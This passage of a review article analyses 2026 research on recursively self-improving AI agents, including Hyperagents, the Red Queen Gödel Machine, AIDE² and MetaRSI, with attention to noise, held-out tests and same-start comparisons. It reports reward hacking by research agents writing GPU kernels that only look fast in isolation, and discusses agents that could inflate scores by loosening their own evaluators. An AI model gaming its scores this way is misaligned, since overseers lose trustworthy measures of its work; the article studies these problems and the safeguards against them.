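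Another is a *persistent memory*, a file of dated notes that later generations can read. In one run, the notes recorded that generation 55 judged 63% of the papers correctly but accepted only 25% of the papers, while generation 64 had a better balance and 61% accuracy. Generation 66 then accepted 94% of the papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. In the next note, the hyperagent attributed this to an earlier correction that went too far, and planned a new prompt with explicit grounds for rejection. The notes therefore preserved a possible reason for the drop, which a score alone would not have shown.

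Some hyperagents also checked whether nearly all their predictions were the same. In one case, this caught a reviewer that accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 63% after the correction. Others based their plans on the number of rounds left, with large design changes while more than five remained and only safe repairs in the last two.

People who build agents usually supply these tools, as in POLARIS, but here the system wrote its own. Some of its code contains careless mistakes, as the code of STOP's improvers did. For example, one function is supposed to summarise the ten most recent results, but the printed code does not sort the files by date, so it may read older ones instead.

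How much each tool contributed is uncertain. The separate transfers show that the meta agent's code produced the gain, but Zhang and colleagues linked the gain to the tracker and the memory by reading the code, without removing the tools one at a time. Simply including earlier results in the instruction might account for most of the gain.

The notes also included lessons that did not last. One hyperagent in the paper-review runs wrote, "for LLMs, use structured processes, not attitude instructions". It replaced a prompt that called for a rigorous reviewer with a two-stage procedure, in which the model first listed a paper's weaknesses and then decided whether to accept it. But the last printed change to the best reviewer replaces both stages and the written reasoning with lists of criteria, a request for a one-word verdict and an instruction to reject when in doubt.

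### Letting the system choose its own parents

In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues also made the rule for drawing parents editable. The system started by drawing them at random, and the newest hyperagent's version of the rule applied in each round. Scores are averages over paper review and robot rewards:

| Rule for drawing parents | Test score |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 (0.407–0.432) |
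| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 (0.387–0.512) |
| Human-written rule | 0.532 (0.384–0.586) |

None of the differences is statistically significant. In every run, the system soon replaced random drawing with a version of the upper confidence bound, the bandit rule that GPT-4 had also proposed in STOP. Later versions added bonuses for variety and recent success, and some explored more when scores stopped changing. Zhang and colleagues think this complexity made the rules too sensitive. The experiment does show that a language model can recall a suitable textbook rule and install it in working code, which GPT-4 failed to do with its bandits in STOP.

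### Do the gains compound?

The strongest claim in *Hyperagents* is that improvements might accumulate across runs. To test this, Zhang and colleagues let the transferred hyperagents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds of mathematics grading. The best agents reached a median test score of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510–0.680) when starting from the crude initial hyperagent.

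The difference is 3 solutions out of 100 and not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is still meaningful because gains are harder to achieve at higher scores. That may be true, but a difference this small is not evidence that one system is better. Transfer clearly helped the hyperagents make faster progress early on, but a system that started from scratch had nearly caught up after 200 rounds.

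Comparison with the earlier test also gives reason to doubt that improvements compound. In that test, transferred hyperagents with frozen meta agents reached 0.630 after 50 rounds. With meta agents that could continue to improve, the median after 200 rounds was only 0.640. If each improvement had made the next one easier, the longer runs should have pulled further ahead. However, the task may leave little room for further gains, because ProofAutoGrader's 0.670 could be close to the best this model can do. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds and suggest that the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason.

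They also gave a transferred meta agent a better starting point, ProofAutoGrader itself. After 200 rounds, the test score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, which includes the problems used in the search, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. The new grader was much better at recognising partial and nearly complete solutions and slightly worse at recognising correct ones. Part of its advantage may be specific to this benchmark, because its prompt lists how often each grade should occur, such as about 6% for "almost correct". Those frequencies would mislead it on a set of solutions with a different mix. The transferred meta agent did improve a grader that already worked, but Zhang and colleagues report no run in which the initial meta agent starts from ProofAutoGrader for comparison.

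### Evaluators that change too

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) extends hyperagents by improving the scoring as well, which could help if fixed scoring limits progress. The name comes from a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. The system stores task agents, evaluators and a meta agent in one editable workspace. An evaluator might be a reviewer that accepts or rejects the papers another agent writes, because no benchmark can score a new paper directly.

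They took their method of choosing parents from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. This method adds up the successes and failures of an agent and all its descendants, and favours agents with a high combined success rate. Unlike the rule in *Hyperagents*, it gives an agent credit for producing good successors.

An agent could easily raise its score if it could also make its evaluator more lenient. The system therefore divides the search into *epochs*:

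1. One evaluator stays frozen for the whole epoch and scores every task agent.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that conferences accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it has a better record on the anchor.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and rescores earlier work as needed.

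Step 3 compares evaluators using a cautious estimate of their accuracy. For an evaluator with S right and F wrong answers, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, which describes the plausible values of its true accuracy. The estimate is about 0.64 for an evaluator that gets 9 out of 10 right and about 0.73 for one that gets 80 out of 100 right, so the one with the longer record is chosen. If each candidate's estimate is within η of its true accuracy and the candidate with the highest estimate is chosen, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the old evaluator.

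Deleting the scores matters because a paper that passed a lenient reviewer might fail a strict one. In a control without deletion, the old scores kept the ranking of agents almost unchanged after a new evaluator replaced the old one.

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with a version that had the same search method and editable meta agents but fixed evaluators. One test was DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the model. Real tests determined whether the code worked, and the changing evaluator was an additional code reviewer. The search used the model's low setting for reasoning effort:

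| Reasoning effort | Model in a simple scaffold | Fixed evaluators | Changing evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The evolved scaffold adds 13.3 points over the simple one at low effort but only 2.7 at high effort. Some of the improvements the search found may therefore duplicate what the model gains by reasoning longer.

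For paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from the system with changing evaluators, compared with 21.8% for fixed evaluators at a similar search cost. One of the four reviewers came from the system with changing evaluators, but the advantage remains without it, at 42.0% compared with 25.7%. The result still depends on AI judgement, and the reviewer from the system with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this bias, Iacob and colleagues rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the conference decisions.

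The results for mathematical proofs are weaker. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a human-designed one averaged 4.07, with standard errors of about 0.4. When Iacob and colleagues left their own grader off the panel, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08.

Both versions in these comparisons could rewrite their meta agents, so the differences measure the value of changing evaluators, not of recursive self-editing. The evaluators also remain tied to an anchor that does not change during the search. The anchor tests how well a reviewer judges existing papers, so it gives only indirect evidence about the new papers that the agents write. Iacob and colleagues did not show any of the new papers to human reviewers.

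## AIDE², 2026: putting a discovered research agent in charge of the rewriting

In *Hyperagents*, the task agent and the meta agent changed together, so Zhang and colleagues had to separate them afterwards to find out which had improved. AIDE² uses one program to work on research tasks and another to rewrite that program, so an experimenter can replace the rewriter and leave everything else the same. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues built AIDE² and tried this replacement in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). They work at Weco AI, which developed AIDE, a research agent that treats machine-learning engineering as a search through a tree of candidate programs (AI Engineer, *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research*).

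### Two loops and a hidden score

The program being rewritten is a research agent. It starts with working code and a way to measure it, such as a script that trains a model and the model's accuracy. It makes one change after another until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both the language model's tokens and running the code. It then chooses one version to submit.

Each task has two scores. The agent receives the public score after every attempt. The private score uses data hidden from the agent and applies only to the version it submits. If x̂_t is the version that agent *a* submits on task t, its grade is the average private score over all T tasks:

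g(a) = (1/T) × the sum of r_priv(x̂_t)

This is a meta-utility like the one in STOP, except that the test data are hidden and the budget is in dollars. The system runs each task several times and averages the scores. The tasks fall into three families: training models, writing heuristics for combinatorial puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the prompts, memory and feedback of other language-model agents, which Srikanth and colleagues call harness engineering.

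In the outer loop, a rewriter R reads the earlier agents and their grades, then edits the code of the best agent so far:

a_k = R(a_0, …, a_{k−1}; g(a_0), …, g(a_{k−1}))

The system grades the new agent on the same tasks with the same budgets. The new agent becomes the incumbent, the version that R edits next, only if its grade is higher than the current incumbent's. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed this test had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so the hidden data affected many decisions.

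R has no subscript because it never changes. In the main run it is AIDE_human, Weco's production agent, which engineers had developed over two years. It uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrites use Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model from Google. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits, and the rewriter and the agent it edits share a basic design. But no accepted rewrite ever takes over the rewriting in this run.

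AIDE²'s main run, unlike any run in STOP, uses one fixed program to do the rewriting in every round. Any gain in this run therefore shows what can be achieved without a better improver.

### The eight-day run

The starting agent, AIDE₀, is a simplified version of AIDE. It can draft a new solution, debug a broken one or improve a working one, and it always builds on the solution with the highest score. The rewriter worked on it for eight days without human help and made 99 proposals. The system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the human-engineered agent's 0.749. In two other complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

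AIDE₀ builds on its best solution, so nearly all its attempts can descend from a single draft. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, instead writes drafts under five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and each later version inherits the strategy label of the one it came from. At each step, the agent chooses a label and works on the best version with that label. It usually chooses by the upper confidence bound, the bandit rule that language models also proposed in STOP and *Hyperagents*. In 30% of steps, it draws a label at random, with better odds for labels that have produced high scores. Every five steps, it also tries to improve the best version overall under a different strategy, which can help when the leading approach has stopped improving.

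The other main change is to memory. AIDE₀ includes every earlier attempt and its output in its prompts for drafting and improving, so these prompts get longer throughout a run. AIDE₈₅ instead includes a short summary of the starting code and recent attempts. If at least 15% of its attempts have had bugs, it adds up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than AIDE₀'s, depending on the benchmark. Shorter prompts allow more attempts on a fixed dollar budget.

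Some of the code has no effect, as in the programs GPT-4 wrote for STOP. One rule is meant to avoid lucky scores by penalising solutions far from the median of the top candidates. But the penalty leaves the candidates in the same order, and when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on later runs, it never changed which solution the agent submitted.

Another change in AIDE₈₅ repaired the scoring on one task, where a single failed test case had crashed the private scoring script for all the others. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system fixed the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The fix was useful, but it may have raised the grade without making the agent any better at research.

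The rewriter tried many textbook methods that failed to beat the incumbent, including separate populations that exchanged solutions, tournaments with a language model as judge, and majority votes among solutions. According to the rewriter's notes, the votes failed because the extra calls used money that could have paid for more search.

### How many acceptances would noise produce?

Some of the seven changes accepted in this run may not be improvements. The run had 99 proposals, and in an example by Chen and colleagues, a loop given 99 useless changes adopts 4.2 of them on average.

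Suppose that AIDE₀ and all 99 proposals are equally good, and that their grades differ only because of independent noise. The system accepts proposal i if its grade is the highest of the i + 1 grades so far. Each of those grades is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability is 1/(i + 1). That is 1/2 for the first proposal, 1/3 for the second and 1/100 for the last. The expected number of acceptances is

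1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

Seven or more would occur in about 11% of such runs. The three runs together accepted 13 rewrites. If the other two runs also had 99 proposals each, noise alone would produce 12.6 on average.

Some proposals crashed and received no grade. Srikanth and colleagues do not say how many, but the count makes little difference because the sum grows slowly. The expected number is 3.8 with 30 crashes and 3.5 with 50.

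The assumptions are only roughly true. All the agents work on the same tasks, so some errors affect every grade equally and cancel out when the system compares two agents. The remaining independent noise still produces 4.2 acceptances on average. Noise would produce none only if the errors were perfectly correlated, the case Chen and colleagues mention. The proposals were not equally good either. One early candidate scored 0.565, far below AIDE₀, and candidates that bad seldom win by luck, so they lower the expected number of false acceptances. The timing also slightly favours real improvement over noise. Noise should produce 1.9 acceptances in the first nine proposals and 2.3 in the other 90, but the run had two and five.

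The size of the rise is somewhat harder to attribute to luck. With 100 equally good agents, the expected rise from noise alone is about 2.5 standard deviations, so a rise of 0.075 would require a standard deviation of about 0.03. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, but they do not give the standard deviation. They also warn that one lucky grade can misdirect the rest of a run, because a wrongly accepted rewrite becomes the code that the rewriter edits next. The lucky grade also raises the score that later rewrites must beat, so the system may reject real improvements.

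The number of acceptances therefore proves little, and better evidence has to come from held-out tasks.

### Four held-out benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the best agents at steps 47 and 85, and the human-engineered agent on four external benchmarks. ALE-Bench uses long optimisation problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions. In FML-Bench, the agent must improve real research code. In the WeatherBench 2 task, it must improve the numerical core of a physics-based weather model, which is unlike anything in the selection tasks.

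| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest performance) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (improvement, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

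The margins are one standard error. AIDE₈₅ beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks, and by more than three standard errors on the first three. The weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent, but both discovered agents found the same family of changes in every run. AIDE₀ and the human-engineered agent found a comparable solution in at most one run. These results are good evidence that the loop produced a better research agent, which the number of acceptances could not show.

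The advantage over the human-engineered agent is less general. It is large on ALE-Bench, where that agent was no better than AIDE₀ after two years of engineering. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the leads of 0.014 and 0.3 points are within the margins of error. Srikanth and colleagues accurately describe the overall result as "matches or exceeds".

The table also gives held-out scores at three points in the run, which is a partial test of whether gains accumulated. Most of the improvement came by step 47. The two rewrites accepted after that clearly improved only the ALE-Bench score, and scores on the other three benchmarks hardly changed.

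Part of the gain came from repairing a weakness in AIDE₀ that the human-engineered agent did not have. AIDE₀'s prompts could grow until they exceeded the model's input limit, which ended five of its FML-Bench runs early. The same problem affects a comparison between models on ALE-Bench. With $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash in AIDE₈₅ scored 1858, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 in AIDE₀ scored 1796. At that budget, 48 of AIDE₀'s runs across the models tested hit the input limit, and Srikanth and colleagues scored them on the best solution found by then. On MLE-Bench, replacing AIDE₀ with AIDE₈₅ made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance.

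### Less reward hacking

A loop that selects agents by score might favour agents that inflate their scores. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this using a new type of task, writing fast routines, called kernels, for graphics processors. The agent could measure a kernel's speed in isolation. Afterwards, they put each kernel into a program that trains a neural network and measured the speed again. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either lost over half of that advantage in the training program or crashed there.

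AIDE₀ did this in 21 of 38 combinations of kernel and training program (55%), AIDE₄₇ in 15 (39%) and AIDE₈₅ in 12 (32%). The human-engineered agent also did it in 15. (When Weco announced AIDE² in July, The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) gave the fall as 63% to 34%.) AIDE₈₅ therefore did it in only three fewer cases than the human-engineered agent. The fall from 21 to 12 is stronger evidence of improvement, though with so few cases some of it could still be due to chance.

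The definition also covers kernels that are honest attempts but work badly in a larger program, so a lower rate may mean that AIDE₈₅ writes code that transfers better, which would also be valuable. One possible cause of the lower rate is an instruction that AIDE₈₅ adds to every prompt for code, which reminds the model that a hidden test will decide the score and tells it to prefer robust solutions. Srikanth and colleagues did not test which of the rewrites was responsible.

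### The rewriter test

So far, AIDE_human had done all the rewriting. For the gains to compound, a discovered agent would have to be better at rewriting than the agent that discovered it. Srikanth and colleagues test this with a same-start comparison (defined earlier) that they call the *ignition test*.

The test used AIDE₄₇, the best agent after 50 steps of the main run, as the code to be improved in both arms. In one arm, AIDE₄₇ was also the rewriter, so it worked on a copy of itself. In the other, AIDE_human remained the rewriter. Each arm had three independent runs of 50 steps.

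| Rewriter | Code it starts from | Runs | Steps per run | Average final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₄₇, discovered | AIDE₄₇ | 3 | 50 | 0.780 |
| AIDE_human, human-engineered | AIDE₄₇ | 3 | 50 | 0.782 |

The improver gain is −0.002, smaller than the differences Srikanth and colleagues treat as noise elsewhere. They plot the range between the lowest and highest run in each arm but do not give the figures. Because the final grades varied between runs, they do not claim that either rewriter is better.

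The discovered agent did get close to its final grade sooner, after about 20 steps compared with about 40. Srikanth and colleagues call this a possible gain in efficiency that three runs are too few to establish. Noise could easily produce such a gap. If all the rewrites were equally good, the highest grade would be equally likely to appear at any step, and averages over three runs would often differ by ten steps or more.

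Three runs per arm could hardly have settled the question anyway. Even if all three runs of one rewriter had finished above all three of the other, that would happen one time in ten with equally good rewriters. The final scores are also the highest of many noisy ones, so scores in both arms would have risen somewhat even if the rewrites were useless. To correct for this, Srikanth and colleagues would have had to test the final agent from each run on the held-out benchmarks.

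They describe the extra runs and tests as prohibitively costly, without giving a figure. The expense comes from grading, because each proposed rewrite has to complete the full set of research tasks several times. The six runs already involved 300 rewrites, three times as many as the main run. At the main run's pace, the six runs would take about 24 days if done one after another.

After step 47, the main run also had AIDE_human rewriting AIDE₄₇. It made 52 more proposals and finished at 0.778, close to both arms of the test, though it isn't a strict replication because the rewriter could also read the earlier agents and their grades. All three results fall between 0.778 and 0.782, which might mean that these tasks leave little room for improvement with Gemini 3 Flash. If so, even a much better rewriter would have had trouble achieving a clearly higher score.

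A better research agent also might not be a better rewriter in this system. One of the main discoveries was a better way to choose which solution to work on next, but in the outer loop a fixed rule makes the rewriter work on the incumbent. If the same rule applied in the ignition test, a better search policy would have had little effect. Shorter prompts may also matter less over 50 steps than in research tasks that can run to several hundred. None of the four external benchmarks covers harness engineering, the family of tasks closest to the rewriter's job, so the held-out gains are little evidence of this skill.

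Although the comparison was inconclusive, the discovered agent took over the rewriting and continued to produce accepted improvements, with no obvious loss compared with a product that people had spent two years engineering. Chen and colleagues count this kind of outcome as a tested claim with an uncertain result, which is more than most work on recursive self-improvement provides.

AIDE_human is a strong baseline, but the discovered agent, AIDE₄₇, descends from AIDE₀, not from AIDE_human. Srikanth and colleagues did not test AIDE₀ as a rewriter. AIDE₄₇ could be much better at rewriting than AIDE₀ and still only equal AIDE_human. A third arm with AIDE₀ as the rewriter would have tested whether the accepted rewrites had made the agent better at rewriting.

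## Does a rewritten improver improve better? The comparisons of 2026

Unlike AIDE², most recursive systems change both the improver and the program it works on in each round. If round 5 brings a larger gain than round 1, the improver may have become better, or the program may have become easy for almost any improver to improve.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two states of a program, A and B, which both score zero. Any improver gains 0.1 on average from A and 0.8 from B. If an earlier improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one seems better by 0.7, although the two are equally good at each state. Real programs can differ like this. One may score zero because its method is wrong, and another because it prints correct answers in a format that the scoring script rejects. A small edit fixes the format, and whichever improver makes it will look impressive.

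A single run supplies only two of the four numbers needed to compare the improvers:

| | Gain from state A | Gain from state B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 | unknown |
| Later improver | unknown | 0.8 |

If only the state matters, the earlier improver would also gain 0.8 from B, and the later one would gain only 0.1 from A. If only the improver matters, the earlier one would gain 0.1 from B and the later one 0.8 from A. Both explanations fit the run perfectly. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the program's state determines which improver works on it, a model in which the improver makes no difference will always fit the data as well as the true one. Repeating the run a hundred times would measure the two known entries more precisely but provide no measurement of the other two.

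A same-start comparison supplies a missing result, for example by also giving B to the earlier improver. The starting programs must be identical, since A and B show that equal scores are not enough. The result holds only for the starting point tested. A late improver might be excellent at refining good programs but worse than the seed at repairing bad ones, so Chen and colleagues recommend stating whether a result concerns one starting point or an average over several.

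### What a frozen improver tests

A more common experiment is to run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with the improver frozen. Promptbreeder, the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* all included a version of it. If the run with the changing improver ends with a higher score, letting the improver change was useful, but the last improver may still be no better than the first.

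Suppose a program has a formatting fault and an arithmetic fault, each of which lowers its score by 10 points. Improver X can repair only the formatting fault, and improver Y only the arithmetic fault. A run that keeps X unchanged gains 10 points and then stops improving. A run that starts with X and rewrites it into Y after the first repair gains 20. The second run gains more because it uses both improvers. Y is no better than X, since either one alone would add 10 points to the original program's score.

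The experiment can also miss a real improvement. If both runs reach the benchmark's maximum score, their final scores are equal even if the changing improver got there much sooner. The result is still useful for deciding whether to make an improver editable, because it measures the effect of that decision over a whole run.

### How often researchers make the comparison

Chen and colleagues surveyed the reported evidence by searching titles and abstracts on arXiv, a server for research papers, for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. They found 173 records up to 17 October 2026, 106 of them posted since 1 September. They kept the 114 studies that ran and evaluated an improvement loop of their own, which excluded surveys, proposals and pure theory. Ninety of these studies describe their own system as recursively self-improving, and 26 of the 90 claim to have produced a better improver.

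| Comparison reported by the 26 studies | Studies |
|---|---|
| Same start, matched budgets | 4 |
| Same start, budgets not stated as matched | 3 |
| Changing improver against a frozen one | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as a different method | 9 |
| None | 3 |

Of the 26 papers, 23 report a comparison involving the improver, but only four report the one that isolates its contribution. The proposed system did better in 22 of the 23, though that may partly reflect which results people choose to publish. AIDE², whose test ended at 0.780 and 0.782, is not among the 26 because Srikanth and colleagues did not claim a better improver.

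The four studies are the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), whose result was mixed, MetaRSI, Sivia and MASS.

Most of the census relies on a language model, which read each paper in full and proposed a code for every item, citing the supporting passage. An independent person coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the model's answers. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174 of them. The model's codes were wrong on about 19% of the items in the sample, and nobody individually checked its codes for the other studies.

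The counts of improver comparisons are more reliable than the rest because a second coder, who could not see the original codes, assessed every relevant study. The two coders agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases, and on whether it was matched, partial or absent in 72%. Eight of the 16 disagreements concerned only whether a study stated equal budgets. Chen and colleagues then applied a stricter rule than either coder had, which removed one of the 26 studies from the same-start group because its later improver started with parts of earlier solutions. If that study were included and budgets were ignored, the count would still be only eight of 26.

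The census also covers only experiments reported in papers that use the phrase, so it cannot show how many researchers made a comparison and left it out. It predates the separate transfer tests in the November version of *Hyperagents*.

### MetaRSI: a better improver with shrinking gains

The most informative of the four is MetaRSI (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*), which is designed to improve a deployed model by writing new training data, editing the scaffold or training the model. A scheduler, which is a language model with instructions, decides what to do next and can also have the instructions for each of the three methods rewritten. A *term* is one complete cycle on a fixed budget. After each term, another agent, which is never revised, reads the record of what worked and revises the scheduler's instructions.

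The main target was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that also filled every role in its own improvement, including the scheduler. Tan and colleagues tested it on command-line tasks, software repairs, 100 hard science questions and 60 mathematics competition problems. The first term raised the average score from 40.0 to 50.9.

The original improver and the revised improver then each worked on a separate copy of the improved system, with the same budget and the same held-out tests. The original added 4.9 points and the revised one 7.2, for an improver gain of 2.3 points.

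The revised improver was ahead on all four benchmarks, by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The largest lead was in mathematics, where 3.3 points is about two problems out of 60. Each figure is the average of five independent runs, whereas 73% of the 90 studies in the census report a single run or do not give the number. But the results tables include no margins of error, so it is hard to judge how precisely five runs measure a difference of 2.3 points.

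The model's weights changed in this experiment because one of the three methods, low-rank adaptation, trains small additions to them. Both copies started with the same weights, so the earlier training cannot explain the gap. But some of the gap may come from training during the second term, so the result does not show what a rewritten improver can do with fixed weights.

The revised improver also had an advantage because its new instructions came from the record of the first term, which covered the same model and the same kinds of task. It may have become better at improving this system without becoming better at improving others. Applying it to a different model would test that.

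Another uncertainty is whether revising the improver was worth the resources it used. Tan and colleagues gave both improvers equal budgets but recorded the resources used for the revision separately. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends this separation because a better improver may not justify the resources used to make it. The published totals imply that the third term of the original improver's run added at least 2.7 points. If revising the improver used as many resources as a whole term, an extra term with the old improver would have gained more than the 2.3 points from the revision, at least in the short run.

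#### Five terms

Tan and colleagues continued both runs to five terms. In one the improver stayed the same, and in the other the system revised it after every term:

| | Original improver | Improver revised each term |
|---|---|---|
| Term 1 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Term 2 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Terms 3 and 4 together | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Term 5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Total gain | 20.7 | 26.2 |

With the revised improver, the gain per term fell from 7.2 to 1.4 in three steps. On average, each gain was therefore the cube root of 1.4/7.2, or 0.58, times the one before. For the original improver the ratio was 0.52. A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress, and each term would gain more than the last only if the ratio were above 1. When a ratio *r* stays below 1, all the gains after a gain *g* add up to no more than

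g × r/(1 − r)

The revisions made the process better but did not make it accelerate. If the ratios stayed the same, the revised improver would add only another 1.9 points after term 5, and the original 0.8, however many terms followed. Their total gains would level off at about 28 and 21.5 points, respectively.

The benchmarks' upper limit does not fully explain the decline. At the start of term 2, the system was 49.1 points short of the maximum of 100, and the revised improver gained 15% of those points. At the start of term 5, the system was 35.2 points short, and the improver gained 4% of them. But the remaining tasks may have been much harder for this model, so an improver could get better while gaining a smaller share of the missing points.

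Tan and colleagues describe the result as compounding because the revised run pulled further ahead in every term. The lead grew from 2.3 points to 5.5, but its growth slowed from 2.3 points in term 2 to 0.7 in term 5. The revised run's gain relative to the other's rose, however, from 1.5 times as large in term 2 to twice as large in term 5. Neither trend shows whether the improver gain grew, because the improvers started from the same system only in term 2.

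They also ran the process on six leading models that outsiders can use only through an interface. The weights stayed fixed, and the system could change only the scaffold and the data that informed it. On the command-line benchmark, the average score rose from 80.0 to 91.3 over three terms, with gains of 7.3, 2.8 and 1.2 points. These are large improvements on strong models, but they shrank even faster, amounting to 37%, 22% and 12% of the points still missing at the start of each term. This experiment did not compare an earlier improver with a later one.

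### Sivia: revising the instructions for revision

Sivia, which Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Sivia*, built to draw the overview figures in research papers, allows a cleaner test with fixed weights. It has a *drawing skill*, a set of text files that guide the drawing, and an *updater*, a text that instructs a language model how to turn feedback into edits to the skill. The updater is the improver. Each iteration has five steps:

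1. The system draws figures for 16 papers, and people describe what is wrong with them.
2. A fixed instruction has the model propose a new updater, using this feedback and a history of earlier edits and their results.
3. The current updater and the proposed one each edit the same drawing skill in response to the same feedback.
4. People compare the two edited skills on eight other papers, without knowing which updater produced which, and choose one.
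5. They compare the chosen skill with the old one on eight more papers. If they accept it, the system adopts the skill together with the updater that produced it.

Every iteration thus contains a small same-start comparison.

After two iterations, Yuan and colleagues gave the initial updater and the learned one the same skill and feedback, then tested the skill each produced on 48 new papers. People checked whether each figure correctly showed ten relations from its paper, such as which component receives another's output. Each updater's skill was tested on two figures per paper, for a total of 960 judgments per updater. The figures made with the learned updater's skill scored 9.90 percentage points higher, which is about 95 more relations shown correctly.

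Yuan and colleagues also ran the frozen version of the experiment, in which the initial updater made all the edits and could propose two candidates each time:

| Version | Relations shown correctly |
|---|---|
| Initial drawing skill | 78.2% |
| Skill learned with the initial updater frozen | 84.2% |
| Skill learned with an updater that could change | 93.5% |

The two designs give similar results in this study, with an advantage of 9.4 points in the frozen comparison and 9.9 points in the comparison from the same start. Both gains are large compared with the 2.3 points in MetaRSI, although the scales have little in common.

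The main weakness is that all the results come from one learning history of two iterations. Another run, with different feedback or different choices by the human judges, might have produced a much better or worse updater. The 960 judgments measure the finished skills precisely, but they don't measure this variation between runs. The same-start test also reused feedback that had helped shape the learned updater, which may have favoured it. People supplied the feedback and decided whether to accept each change. Sivia is evidence that a model can write better revision instructions when people judge the results, which is a more favourable situation than most recursive systems face.

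### Weaker evidence from other systems

In MASS, the fourth system with a matched comparison, one model acts as agent, judge and optimiser. Chen and colleagues report that its next-generation model did better than the original at optimising the same tasks. But language-model judges scored these gains, and one of the two outside judges had also written the training tasks. On two benchmarks with executable tests, scores fell from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1.

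A held-out test can still overstate an improver's gains if its judge has the same biases as the judge used during improvement. Suppose an improver learns to write longer answers, and the original judge scores them 5 points higher even though they are no better. If the new judge shares 60% of that bias, the held-out test will overstate the gain by 3 points. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which the share of answers a judge passed rose from 72% to 94% while the share that were exactly correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

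*RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a design that could show whether improvers keep getting better. A meta agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, improves a much smaller task agent by training it, editing its scaffold or revising its answers. Only the task agent's weights can change. After each round, the meta agent writes skills and principles based on what happened, for later use.

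Chen and colleagues applied the meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 to the same initial task agent and reported that the evolved ones did better. Comparing five improvers from one starting point can test for compounding, because it can show whether each gain is larger than the last. But the study does not report matched budgets, and a meta agent with a longer list of skills may also use more computation per attempt. The census records no repeated runs with held-out results.

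RSIFlow compared a fixed meta agent with one that could learn. With a four-billion-parameter task agent, the average score across coding, tool use and question answering rose from 37.5 to 45.5 with the fixed meta agent and to 51.2 with the learning one. The fixed meta agent therefore accounted for 8.0 points of the 13.7-point gain, and learning added the other 5.7. In tool use, however, the fixed meta agent produced no improvement.

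An older study, *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2024), also applied successive versions of an improver, from iterations 1 to 3, to the same seed model. The improver was a model trained by reinforcement learning to invent algorithms that improve models. Chen and colleagues classify the outcome as favourable but the budgets as only partly matched. Because the improver's own weights changed, its progress may owe more to training than to any rewritten code.

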